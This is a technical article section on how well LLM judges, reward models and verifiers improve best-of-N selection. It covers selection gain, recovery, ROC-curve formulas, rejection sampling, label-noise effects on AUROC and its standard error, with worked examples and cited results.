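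### A judge with moderate correlation and little gain

Landesberg examined how well a prompted judge's overall correlation with reference scores, a common check on such judges, predicts selection gain. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' replies, with four candidate responses to each prompt. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B, one from the same model with different instructions and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100. Because most prompts were open-ended, the reference was a stored quality score between 0 and 1 instead of a correctness label, so the gain is an increase in average quality.

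Across all responses, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores lowered the correlation to 0.27. Recovery was only 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). The judge picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about a quarter for a random pick. Differences between prompts, which don't affect the choice of response, made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's.

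Ties caused much of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt had the same score in 67% of comparisons. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score, and the system had to choose between them at random. Landesberg gives the example of four responses with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the pick is random and its expected quality is 0.74. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help. For five judges, it raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 points.

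Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare two responses directly, with the option of calling a tie. On 7,000 pairs, this cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores were tied but the reference ranked one response higher. When comparing directly, GPT-5 chose a response in 97.9% of those pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that its separate scores didn't show.

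Landesberg warns against expecting the same improvement elsewhere. The test was best-of-2, which is easier than best-of-4, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, which raised recovery. The improvement also reversed in a stricter test, where the judge compared all six pairs among four responses. For GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% with direct comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. For GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% and 79.8%, respectively. Direct comparison also used at least twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and recovery with GPT-5's separate scores was nearly four times as high as in the main study, so the two tests must differ in more than the method of comparison. Averaging repeated scores is an alternative to direct comparison. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per response cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score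 from 99% to 29% and raised the accuracy of the pick from 48.4% to 51.4%.

The main study's candidates came from several models and prompts, whereas best-of-N usually samples one generator repeatedly. Landesberg tested repeated sampling from one generator in a pilot with 24 prompts, where the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2%. In a larger test with correctness labels, on 512 mathematics prompts, the overall correlation was lower, at 0.38, but recovery was higher, at 30%. Overall correlation is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gain.

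Overall correlation may still be useful for choosing between judges. On 500 of the main prompts, recovery for five judges ranged from 18.6% to 69.4%. Ranking the judges by overall correlation gave the same order as ranking them by recovery, while ranking them by within-prompt correlation swapped two of them. Five judges are too few to justify preferring one measure over the other, but the result suggests that overall correlation can be informative when all the judges score the same responses.

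### Why a gain doesn't describe the critic alone

The generator limits how much any critic can gain over a random pick. If each of four independent answers is correct with probability 0.5, the maximum gain is 44 percentage points. It falls to 24 points if the probability is 0.1, and to 10 points if the probability is 0.9. The maximum gain is zero if the generator always answers half the questions correctly and always fails on the other half, even though its average accuracy is again 50%.

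*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) shows that selection gain depends heavily on the spread of answers. A generator wrote short text-transformation programs based on a few visible examples. An exact checker discarded programs that failed those examples, a critic chose among the rest, and hidden examples determined whether the choice was correct. Over six splits of the data, the critic beat a simple pick from the same programs by an average of 9.1 points. In the two splits that Strozzi examined in detail, the whole gain came from the roughly one in five tasks where the remaining programs disagreed on the hidden examples. Across all six splits, the critic raised the average success rate on such tasks from 53% to 93%.

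With two visible examples, the ceiling was 14.5 points above the simple pick. With five, it was 3 points above, so even a perfect critic could have gained only 3 points. Strozzi chose two examples because they left the most room for a critic, so the gain of 9.1 points was measured in a favourable setting.

Recovery accounts for how much improvement is possible but not for how hard the choice is. When Landesberg included the deliberately bad response for each prompt, the same judge's recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though its ability to separate the four similar responses had not changed.

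Selection gain also depends on the number of samples, N. The ceiling can only rise with N, but the critic's accuracy can fall, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong answer with a very high score. Bhatnagar saw a small drop on one group of prompts, where accuracy peaked at 20 images and was 0.6 points lower at 32. A gain measured at N = 4 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the gain at N = 100.

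Whether a critic helps at all can depend on the selection rule. In *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several rules on the same answers and scores. Their critics were process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. The figures below are average accuracies for five generators on MATH problems, with 32 answers per problem.

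| Critic | Best-of-32 | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Weighted vote with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 52.7% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 58.3% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 61.8% | 57.1% | 60.8% | 63.3% |

The first critic seems harmful in best-of-N but slightly useful in a weighted vote. The second scored higher than the majority vote on average in best-of-32, but not for every generator. It scored 54.2% compared with the majority vote's 51.3% on answers from Mistral-7B, and 58.0% compared with 60.6% on answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B.

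The last column lets a low-scoring response count against its own answer. Kuang and colleagues derived this rule by assuming that responses are independent and that all wrong answers to a question are equally likely. The best weight for a response is then

log (chance of this score if correct / chance of this score if incorrect) + log (q(m − 1) / (1 − q))

where q is the generator's accuracy on the question and m is the number of different answers. With q = 0.5 and m = 3, the second term is log 2, or 0.69. If a response's score is five times as likely for an incorrect response as for a correct one, the first term is −1.61 and the weight is −0.92. More responses of this kind should make the system less inclined to return their answer, whereas an ordinary weighted vote would make it more inclined. Generators often repeat the same mistake, so the assumptions rarely hold exactly, but the penalties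 improved the average for all three critics.

An ordinary weighted vote can choose a wrong answer even when the critic ranks the responses perfectly. In the earlier example from Zhou and colleagues, the only correct response had the highest score but lost to four that shared a wrong answer. They add that the wrong answer would win whichever of the five responses scored highest. Best-of-5, by contrast, would succeed if the correct response scored highest and fail otherwise. The accuracy of a weighted vote therefore can't measure how well a critic ranks answers.

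When a critic supplies one vote among several, its accuracy matters only in close cases, where a single vote can change the result. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, replaced one of seven votes on mathematics problems with a verdict from a second model. Of 570 cases, 59 were close. Accuracy in those 59 rose by 24.2 points, or about 2.5 points over all 570. When the two models swapped roles, accuracy in the close cases fell by 11.2 points. In a small test on code, the second model was right 87% of the time overall but only 36% of the time in the 14 close cases, and accuracy there fell by 24.5 points. Shu's votes were correctness labels, which a real system wouldn't have. With ordinary voting on the answers themselves, the benefit in the first experiment remained, but the loss after the swap shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

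## How AUROC translates into selection gain

The generator's base rate π on a question and the critic's ROC curve for answers to that question together determine the accuracy of best-of-N on it. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves this and derives exact formulas, assuming that the N answers are independent samples and that the critic scores each one separately. With two answers, π and AUROC are enough to calculate the gain. With more answers, the result depends increasingly on the left end of the ROC curve, so critics with the same AUROC can reach very different accuracies.

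### Two answers

Suppose the generator answers a question correctly with probability π, and we sample two answers. Both are correct with probability π², and then any choice is right. Both are incorrect with probability (1 − π)², and then any choice is wrong. The remaining case is one answer of each kind, which has probability 2π(1 − π). The critic then chooses correctly with a probability equal to its AUROC, because that is what AUROC means. So

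accuracy = π² + 2π(1 − π) × AUROC

A random pick has an accuracy of π. Since π² − π = −π(1 − π), subtracting it leaves

selection gain = π(1 − π)(2 × AUROC − 1)

With an AUROC of 0.8, the formula gives these results:

| Base rate π | Chance of one answer of each kind | Accuracy with the critic | Gain | Gain of a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.154 | 0.054 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.150 | 0.25 |
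| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.954 | 0.054 | 0.09 |

The same critic produces almost three times as large a gain on a question of medium difficulty as on an easy or a hard one, because the two answers are more often one correct and one incorrect. Recovery is 60% in every row. A perfect critic's gain is π(1 − π), so recovery at N = 2 is always 2 × AUROC − 1, the Gini coefficient.

For a whole test, let p_q be the base rate on question q and A_q the critic's AUROC among answers to that question. The average gain is the average of p_q(1 − p_q)(2A_q − 1). If every question has the same number of sampled answers, p_q(1 − p_q) is proportional to the number of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to question q. The average gain is therefore

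average of p_q(1 − p_q) × (2 × within-question AUROC − 1)

where the within-question AUROC gives every pair equal weight. How the critic ranks answers to different questions doesn't enter the formula at all.

In Zhou and colleagues' test, for example, the logit gap had an average AUROC of 0.799 when pooled across questions but only 0.583 on same-question pairs. Putting the pooled figure into the formula gives an expected recovery of 60% at N = 2, but the correct figure is about 17%.

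Using the average base rate in the formula is also a mistake. If half the questions have a base rate of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the average is 0.5, and the formula gives a gain of 0.15 at an AUROC of 0.8. The actual gain is 0.054, which is the table's value for both kinds of question.

### More than two answers

For larger N, it is easier to calculate the chance that the critic picks an incorrect answer. Take any one of the N answers. It is incorrect with probability 1 − π. If it is incorrect, let F be the share of all incorrect answers that score above it. Without ties, F is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The critic picks this answer if the other N − 1 all score lower, and each of them does so with probability

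ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F))

Here T(F) is the height of the ROC curve at a false positive rate of F. The first term covers incorrect answers and the second covers correct ones. Averaging over F and adding up the chances for all N answers gives

accuracy = 1 − N(1 − π) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF

A critic that ranks at random has T(F) = F, so ψ(F) = 1 − F and the accuracy is π. A perfect critic has T(F) = 1 everywhere, so the formula gives the oracle ceiling, 1 − (1 − π)^N.

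When N = 2, raising the ROC curve by a small amount has the same effect wherever it happens, so only the area under it matters. For larger N, the effect of a small rise at F is proportional to the weight ψ(F)^(N−2), which is greatest at the left end of the curve, where F is close to 0. When N = 8, for example, a point where ψ is 0.95 has 47 times the weight of a point where ψ is 0.5.

The reason is that a correct answer is chosen only if it outscores the highest-scoring incorrect answer in the sample. With π = 0.3, a sample of eight contains 5.6 incorrect answers on average, and a sample of a hundred contains 70. The highest-scoring of 70 incorrect answers is typically in the top 1.4% of the incorrect answers the generator could give. Whether the critic scores the other 98.6% low or very low then makes almost no difference to the choice, even though those answers account for almost all of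 the AUROC.

As N grows without limit, only the very start of the curve matters. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the curve starts at the origin with a slope of T′(0), accuracy approaches

T′(0)π / (T′(0)π + 1 − π)

The ROC curve's slope at the origin is the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate among the highest scores. As the generator samples more answers, the accuracy of the selected answer approaches the precision of a critic that accepts only those with the highest scores. The odds of being correct at this limit are the generator's odds multiplied by the slope. With a slope of 9 and a base rate of 0.1, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so accuracy can't exceed 0.5 however many answers the generator samples. The exception is a curve that starts above the origin, where some correct answers outscore every incorrect one. A large enough sample will almost certainly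 contain such an answer, so accuracy approaches 1.

### Three critics compared

Suppose the generator has a base rate of 0.3 on a question, and three critics score its answers. These critics are different from the ones with the same letters in earlier examples.

- Critic A scores 60% of the correct answers above every incorrect one and can't distinguish the rest from incorrect answers. Its ROC curve starts at a height of 0.6 and runs straight to (1, 1).
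- Critic B scores 60% of the incorrect answers below every correct one and can't distinguish the rest from correct answers. Its curve runs straight from the origin to (0.4, 1) and then stays at 1.
- Critic C is like critic A, but only 40% of the correct answers outscore every incorrect one.

Critics A and B both have an AUROC of 0.8, and critic C has 0.7. Because their curves are simple, the integral reduces to a short formula for accuracy, which is 1 − 0.7 × 0.82^(N−1) for A, 0.517 × (1 − 0.42^N) for B and 1 − 0.7 × 0.88^(N−1) for C.

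| N | Critic A (AUROC 0.8) | Critic B (AUROC 0.8) | Critic C (AUROC 0.7) | Perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.384 | 0.510 |
| 4 | 0.614 | 0.501 | 0.523 | 0.760 |
| 8 | 0.826 | 0.517 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
| 16 | 0.964 | 0.517 | 0.897 | 0.997 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 0.517 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

Critics A and B perform equally well at N = 2 because they have the same AUROC. At N = 8, A recovers 82% of the possible gain and B only 34%. Critic C has a lower AUROC than B and does worse at N = 2, but it is better than B at N = 4 and almost 20 percentage points ahead at N = 8.

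Critic B's gain comes mostly from the first few samples. It reliably identifies 42% of the generator's answers as incorrect, and once the sample contains at least one answer from the other 58%, it picks from those at random. Just over half of them are correct (0.30 out of 0.58), which gives the limit of 0.517. Critic A can't rule out any answer, but it reliably identifies 18% of the generator's answers as correct, and each extra sample is another chance to find one.

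A partial AUROC would predict this order better than the full one. Over false positive rates from 0 to 0.1, the average true positive rate is 0.62 for A, 0.43 for C and 0.125 for B. In practice, this measurement has to compare answers to the same question, and a pool with only ten incorrect answers provides little information about false positive rates below 0.1.

### When more answers make things worse

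Dorner and colleagues proved that accuracy never falls as N increases if the ROC curve is concave. The slope of a concave curve never increases from left to right, so a higher score never indicates lower odds of being correct. When each answer to a question has a fixed correctness label, extra samples can therefore reduce accuracy only if the critic's curve is not concave.

The typical cause is a small group of incorrect answers that the critic rates above all the correct ones. Suppose this group makes up 5% of incorrect answers and the critic otherwise ranks perfectly, so its AUROC is 0.95. With a base rate of 0.3, best-of-N succeeds if the sample has at least one correct answer and none of the overrated ones. The probability of this is 0.965^N − 0.665^N, which rises to 0.722 at N = 7, then falls to 0.320 at N = 32 and 0.028 at N = 100. It falls because larger samples are more likely to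 contain an overrated answer, which the critic will pick over any correct one.

The opposite case is a critic that scores 5% of correct answers above every incorrect one and ranks the rest at random. Its AUROC is 0.525, which most evaluators would dismiss as chance, but at N = 100 and the same base rate, its selection accuracy is 0.843. With many samples, AUROC alone therefore puts almost no upper or lower limit on selection accuracy.

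Accuracy does fall with some real critics, as it did with Bhatnagar's image critic. On any test, a drop in average accuracy larger than sampling noise is a sign that the critic gives its highest scores to incorrect answers on at least some questions.

### Results at small N do not predict results at large N

Dorner and colleagues proved that accuracy measured at a few values of N can't be extrapolated to larger N without further knowledge of the critic. If a critic's accuracy approaches a limit below 1, then for any largest tested N and any margin of error, there is a second critic whose accuracy stays within that margin of the first's at every tested N but eventually falls to 0. There is also a third whose accuracy matches equally well but eventually reaches 1.

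The proof changes the ROC curve only where the false positive rate is below some tiny value δ. If this change makes a share δ of the incorrect answers outscore every correct one, it can alter accuracy by at most (1 − π)Nδ. With π = 0.3, N up to 8 and δ = 1/600, that is less than one percentage point, which few experiments could detect. But with enough samples, at least one of those incorrect answers will almost always be present, and one will be selected.

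If the evaluator knows that the ROC curve is concave, accuracy can't fall, so the results so far are a lower bound. They still don't give a useful upper bound, because a concave curve can also be changed near the origin so that accuracy eventually reaches 1.

These results show what is possible, and real critics may behave more regularly than the constructed ones. The theorem also concerns the limit, so it doesn't rule out a careful prediction from N = 8 to N = 10. But it means a claim about best-of-100 needs a test with about 100 answers per question.

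### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is the early stopping described earlier, without a limit on the number of attempts. The system returns the first answer that reaches a threshold, so its accuracy is the precision at that threshold. If the threshold has a true positive rate of t and a false positive rate of f, each answer passes with probability πt + (1 − π)f. Therefore

average number of answers = 1 / (πt + (1 − π)f)

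A stricter threshold requires more answers and, if the ROC curve is concave, gives an accuracy at least as high.

Dorner and colleagues proved that when the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N if both use the same number of answers on average. For critics A and B, the difference is as follows.

| Average number of answers | A: best-of-N | A: rejection sampling | B: best-of-N | B: rejection sampling |
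|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.454 | 0.426 | 0.517 |
| 4 | 0.614 | 0.761 | 0.501 | 0.517 |

At its strictest useful threshold, critic A accepts only answers that score higher than every incorrect one. The accepted answer is always correct and takes an average of 5.6 samples to find, whereas best-of-8 is correct 82.6% of the time. Critic B's accuracy reaches its limit of 51.7% at an average of 1.7 samples, and stricter thresholds use more samples without improving it.

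Rejection sampling has the advantage because its threshold is fixed. In best-of-N, the winner has to score higher than the best of the other N − 1 answers, and that score varies from sample to sample, so a poor answer sometimes wins because the others are worse. Rejection sampling with the same average compute sets the threshold at the average level every time. If the ROC curve is concave, a fixed threshold lets through no more incorrect answers than a varying one with the same average.

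Both methods approach the same limit as the number of answers grows. Early results with rejection sampling predict that limit just as poorly, because the first gains depend on the top right corner of the ROC curve, where the critic rejects only its lowest-scoring answers. Critic B leads A by 0.517 to 0.411 with an average of 1.7 answers, but A is far ahead with four.

Rejection sampling also has drawbacks. The user controls the number of answers only indirectly, through the threshold, and the attempts are hard to run in parallel. The proof applies to one question at a time, with a threshold that gives the chosen average number of answers on that question. A real system usually sets one threshold for all questions, so it also needs scores that are comparable across questions. If the generator never answers a question correctly, the system may sample for a long time and still return a wrong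 answer.

### Tests on GSM8K and MATH500

To test the formulas, Dorner and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to each of a few GSM8K questions, using Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and critics. Each critic reasoned step by step before rating a response from 0 to 10, and in some tests they averaged five such ratings to get a finer score. They estimated the ROC curve for each question, used it to predict both methods' accuracy, and then simulated the methods by resampling the responses.

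The predictions were very close to the simulated accuracies. For a Llama generator on one question, the errors stayed below one percentage point, even though one critic's curve was not quite concave. This confirms that the formulas also work with tied scores, which the derivation above excludes, as long as best-of-N breaks ties at random and straight lines join the points of the ROC curve. However, the ROC curves and the simulated accuracies came from the same responses, so the test doesn't show how well a curve estimated from one set of responses would predict accuracy on another. With fewer than 1,000 responses, the left end of the curve would also be much less certain.

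Best-of-N accuracy at small N can be a poor guide to accuracy at larger N. On one question answered by Qwen3-1.7B, different critics had nearly the same accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged, because their ROC curves had different slopes at the origin.

They also ran both methods on the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as critics. Rejection sampling stopped after 25 attempts, and a question with no accepted answer counted as wrong. On both datasets, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-N with few samples, but the difference disappeared with more. On GSM8K, the two critics did equally well with few samples, but a clear gap opened between them as the number grew. The proofs don't cover averages over many questions, so these results are evidence that the same patterns hold there. However, the results come from one small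 generator and only from mathematics, and rejection sampling could use only a limited number of samples because its threshold could go no higher than a perfect rating from the critic.

### A critic with a known error rate

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested selection with a critic of exactly known quality. A one-billion-parameter base model, OLMo-2, generated 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. The critic was a program that checked each final answer against the answer key but reversed its verdict at random with a fixed probability. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the critic has the same true and false positive rates as the earlier yes-or-no example (0.9 and 0.1), and so an AUROC of 0.9. Because the reversals don't depend on the question, this is also the expected AUROC within each question.

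| Verdicts reversed | AUROC | Slope at the origin | Recovery expected at N = 2 | Accuracy at N = 32 | Recovery at N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | vertical | 100% | 0.772 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 9 | 80% | 0.531 | 57% |
| 30% | 0.7 | 2.3 | 40% | 0.287 | 14% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.211 | 0% |

A random pick had an accuracy of 0.209, and a majority vote reached 0.455. A critic with an AUROC of 0.9 lost 43% of the possible gain at N = 32, although an AUROC that high is usually considered very good. A critic with an AUROC of 0.7 did much worse than the majority vote. Critic C in the invented example also had an AUROC of 0.7, but it recovered nearly all of the possible gain at N = 32 because its ROC curve starts above the origin.

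The formula for large N predicts an accuracy of 0.70 for a slope of 9 if every question has a base rate of 0.209. The measured accuracy of 0.531 is lower because the questions differ in difficulty. On 23% of them, none of the 32 answers was correct. On a question with only one correct answer among the 32, about three of the 31 incorrect ones also get a "yes", and the critic would choose the correct answer only about 27% of the time. A perfect critic would always choose it, so the oracle ceiling counts such questions as correct.

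Hou argues that selection is fragile because it depends on the top of the ranking, where the candidates are closest together, and that this gets worse with more samples. This argument fits graded scores better than yes-or-no verdicts. Here, best-of-32 amounts to a random choice among the answers marked correct, so its accuracy on each question is the precision of a "yes" verdict. More samples don't reduce that precision. Recovery falls with N because the best achievable accuracy keeps rising after the critic's accuracy has levelled off.

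Another bad critic, which approved any answer in the required format regardless of content, did even worse. It reached 0.213 at N = 32, about the same as picking at random.

The same critics did less harm as rewards in training. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two training runs produced 91% and 106% of the improvement from correct verdicts, although there was only one run with correct verdicts to compare against. A correct answer still earns an average reward of 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.1, and training averages over many answers, while selection depends on individual verdicts. Dorner and colleagues suggest that the limit for selection may also apply to training, because an ideally trained model would produce exactly the answers that rejection sampling accepts. Hou's result doesn't contradict this, because a model could reach that limit only by learning which wrong answers the critic approves,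 and random reversals follow no pattern it could easily learn.

Real critics make systematic mistakes, such as approving the same plausible error each time the generator repeats it. Their recovery can therefore differ much from the table's figures at the same AUROC.

### AUROC and best-of-64 side by side

Kim and colleagues measured AUROC and best-of-N accuracy for several trained critics. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters generated 64 answers to each of 448 competition mathematics problems per benchmark. The critics were a probe like Zhang and colleagues', a process reward model with 7 billion parameters, and the multi-sequence verifier, which is a single transformer layer. A one-answer version of the verifier has the same design but processes each answer alone.

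| Benchmark | Critic | Pooled AUROC | Random pick | Best-of-4 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Probe | 0.946 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.490 |
| AIME | One-answer verifier | 0.947 | 0.275 | 0.376 | 0.462 |
| OlympiadBench | Probe | 0.902 | 0.411 | 0.473 | 0.511 |
| OlympiadBench | One-answer verifier | 0.893 | 0.411 | 0.468 | 0.463 |
| Omni-MATH | Probe | 0.884 | 0.243 | 0.289 | 0.334 |
| Omni-MATH | Process reward model | 0.883 | 0.243 | 0.293 | 0.339 |
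| Omni-MATH | One-answer verifier | 0.871 | 0.243 | 0.288 | 0.318 |

On AIME, the probe and the one-answer verifier had almost the same AUROC and the same best-of-4 accuracy, but the probe was 2.8 points better at N = 64. With Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, the probe's lead at N = 64 was larger (0.522 against 0.455), even though its AUROC was slightly lower (0.953 against 0.956).

On OlympiadBench, the one-answer verifier's accuracy rose to 0.490 at N = 16 and then fell to 0.463 at N = 64, slightly below its accuracy at N = 4. Unless the fall is due to chance, Dorner and colleagues' theorem implies that the verifier's ROC curve is non-concave on at least one question. The standard deviation across five training runs was 0.011 at N = 64, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the fall. But all the runs used the same problems and answers, so the fall could still be due to chance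 in that sample.

Two things could explain the mismatch between AUROC and selection performance in these results. First, the AUROCs appear to be pooled across problems. If so, they mostly reflect how the critics rank answers to different problems. Second, even a within-question AUROC would give too little weight to the highest-scoring incorrect answers when N is 64. Determining how much each contributes would require the ROC curve for each problem, not just the published averages.

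Weighted voting provides some evidence that pooling matters. Kim and colleagues also replaced the probe's scores with weighted-vote totals, rescaled to sum to one for each problem, which removes much of the information about which problems are hard. On the MATH benchmark, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.835, but its best-of-64 accuracy rose slightly, from 0.743 to 0.750.

Large differences in AUROC were a better guide to best-of-64 accuracy. The full multi-sequence verifier, which sees all 64 answers together, had an AUROC of 0.929 on Omni-MATH and the highest best-of-64 accuracy, 0.354. With a small Llama model on MATH, the one-answer verifier, the probe and the full verifier had AUROCs of 0.729, 0.786 and 0.951, and their best-of-64 accuracies were in the same order, at 0.167, 0.239 and 0.378. The formulas in *ROC-n-reroll* don't apply directly to the full verifier, because its score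 for an answer depends on the other answers in the sample. Adding answers can change the scores, so even an exact ROC curve measured with 16 answers would not determine its accuracy with 64.

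## How wrong labels and small samples distort the scores

Correctness labels are often wrong, and many tests contain only a few dozen correct or incorrect answers. Random labelling errors make a critic look worse than it is, but a critic that tends to make the same mistakes as the labeller can look much better than it is. Small samples can distort the score in either direction.

### How labels go wrong

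Unit tests run a program on only a few inputs. If the tests for a sorting function never include a list with repeated values, a program that drops duplicates will pass them and get a label of 1.

String matching can mark correct answers wrong and wrong answers right. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both the answer and a reference. Its usual version, the F1 score, falls when either text contains extra words. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29, just below a common threshold of 0.3, so it counts as wrong. If the reference is that full sentence, the answer "The capital of France is Lyon" scores 0.83 and counts as right.

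An answer key can't be used to detect bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Cobbe and colleagues' labels counted such solutions as correct, and a generator that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. This is harmless if users need only the final answer, but if they also rely on the reasoning, it lowers the AUROC of a critic that correctly gives these solutions low scores.

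A grading model can handle different wordings, but it may favour a certain style or length. It may also accept the critic's mistakes, as the automatic judge did in Bhatnagar's test.

### Random errors pull AUROC towards 0.5

Let α be the share of wrong labels among answers marked correct, and β the share among answers marked incorrect. Suppose that the errors are unrelated to the critic's score, once we know whether an answer is really correct. To compute AUROC, we draw one answer marked correct and one marked incorrect. There are three cases:

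- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − α)(1 − β). The answer marked correct scores higher with a probability equal to the true AUROC.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability αβ. The chance is then 1 − AUROC.
- One label is wrong, so both answers really belong to the same class. The chance is then ½.

Adding these up gives

observed AUROC − ½ = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − ½)

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this for a general class of label errors. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the factor is 0.85. A true AUROC of 0.9 then appears as 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.84, and even a perfect critic's AUROC appears as 0.925.

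The shares α and β depend on the base rate as well as on the labeller. Suppose a labeller mislabels 5% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones. If half the answers are correct, α and β are both 0.05, and a true AUROC of 0.9 appears as 0.86. If only a tenth are correct, there are more incorrect answers to mislabel, so 32% of the answers marked correct are really incorrect, and the same AUROC appears as 0.77. A critic can therefore seem to do worse on a harder task even when its true AUROC and the labeller's error rates are unchanged.

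The factor is the same for every critic tested on the same labels, so random errors don't change which critic is better, as long as α + β is below 1. But they make the difference between critics smaller and harder to detect. An evaluator who checks a sample of labels by hand can estimate α and β and reverse the formula, but this gives the wrong answer if the errors are related to the scores.

### Shared errors can raise AUROC

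Suppose there are 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, and half of each group are long. A critic that outputs "yes" for every short answer and "no" for every long one has a true AUROC of 0.5. A string-matching labeller then marks 20 of the 25 long correct answers as incorrect because of their extra words. Of the 30 answers still marked correct, 25 are short (0.83), compared with 25 of the 70 marked incorrect (0.36). The yes-or-no formula now gives the same critic an AUROC of ½(1 + 0.83 − 0.36) = 0.74.

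In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in common evaluations. Four models with about 7 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, each in a brief but complete sentence. The researchers then computed AUROC for eight confidence measures, changing only the method that labelled the answers. They tried seven methods, including word overlap, similarity between text embeddings and a prompted judge that saw the reference answer.

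Changing the labelling method changed the ranking of the confidence measures as well as their AUROCs. Answer length explains much of the change. The probability of the whole answer falls with every added token, and its rank correlation with length was −0.9. ROUGE-L also labelled short answers correct more often, with correlations between −0.5 and −0.7 depending on the threshold, while the judge's labels had a correlation of about zero. Scoring answers by their length alone was competitive under most of the overlap and embedding methods, but ranked last under the judge.

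A critic trained on biased labels can learn the bias. A probe trained on ROUGE-L labels had a correlation of −0.7 with length, compared with 0.0 for the same kind of probe trained on the judge's labels.

To find out which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people check each of 450 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement. Kappa was 0.83 to 0.86 among the people and 0.80 to 0.85 between the judge and the people. Between ROUGE-L and the people, it was 0.45 to 0.47 with a threshold of 0.1, but 0 with a threshold of 0.5, which several earlier papers had used.

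This is strong evidence against using word overlap to label full-sentence answers to short factual questions. The evidence for the judge is narrower, because the human check covered only one generator, Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was a larger model from the same family. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human judgements before using it on a new task. They also warn that using one model as both labeller and critic could inflate AUROC.

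They describe AUROC under random label errors as "noisy but unbiased", which is slightly wrong. Their own derivation shows the same pull towards 0.5 as Menon and colleagues' formula. Random errors do leave the order of the critics unbiased.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how large the effect can be by comparing ROUGE-L labels with labels from a prompted judge, GPT-4o-Mini. The results below are for answers by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were on average. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers. eRank measures how many dimensions the hidden states effectively use.

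| Score | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

eRank was the best of the three scores under ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy was best under the judge's labels. In a human check of 200 answers, the judge's agreement with people was 0.72 and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. The sample deliberately included many answers that the two labelled differently, so ROUGE-L probably does better on ordinary answers. But if ROUGE-L's extra errors were random, they would have lowered AUROC. AUROC was higher under ROUGE-L, which suggests that ROUGE-L and the scores make some of the same errors.

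The bias can also lower a critic's AUROC. With a Llama model on trivia questions, perplexity's AUROC was 0.733 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.789 with the judge's labels.

### The standard error of AUROC

Even with perfect labels, AUROC varies from one sample of answers to another. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a widely used formula for its standard error. With A for the AUROC, n₁ correct answers and n₀ incorrect ones,

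standard error = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)}

Q₁ is the chance that two random correct answers both outscore one random incorrect answer, and Q₂ is the chance that one random correct answer outscores two random incorrect ones. Both terms are needed because pairs that share an answer are not independent. The evaluator can estimate Q₁ and Q₂ by counting these cases in the data or use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

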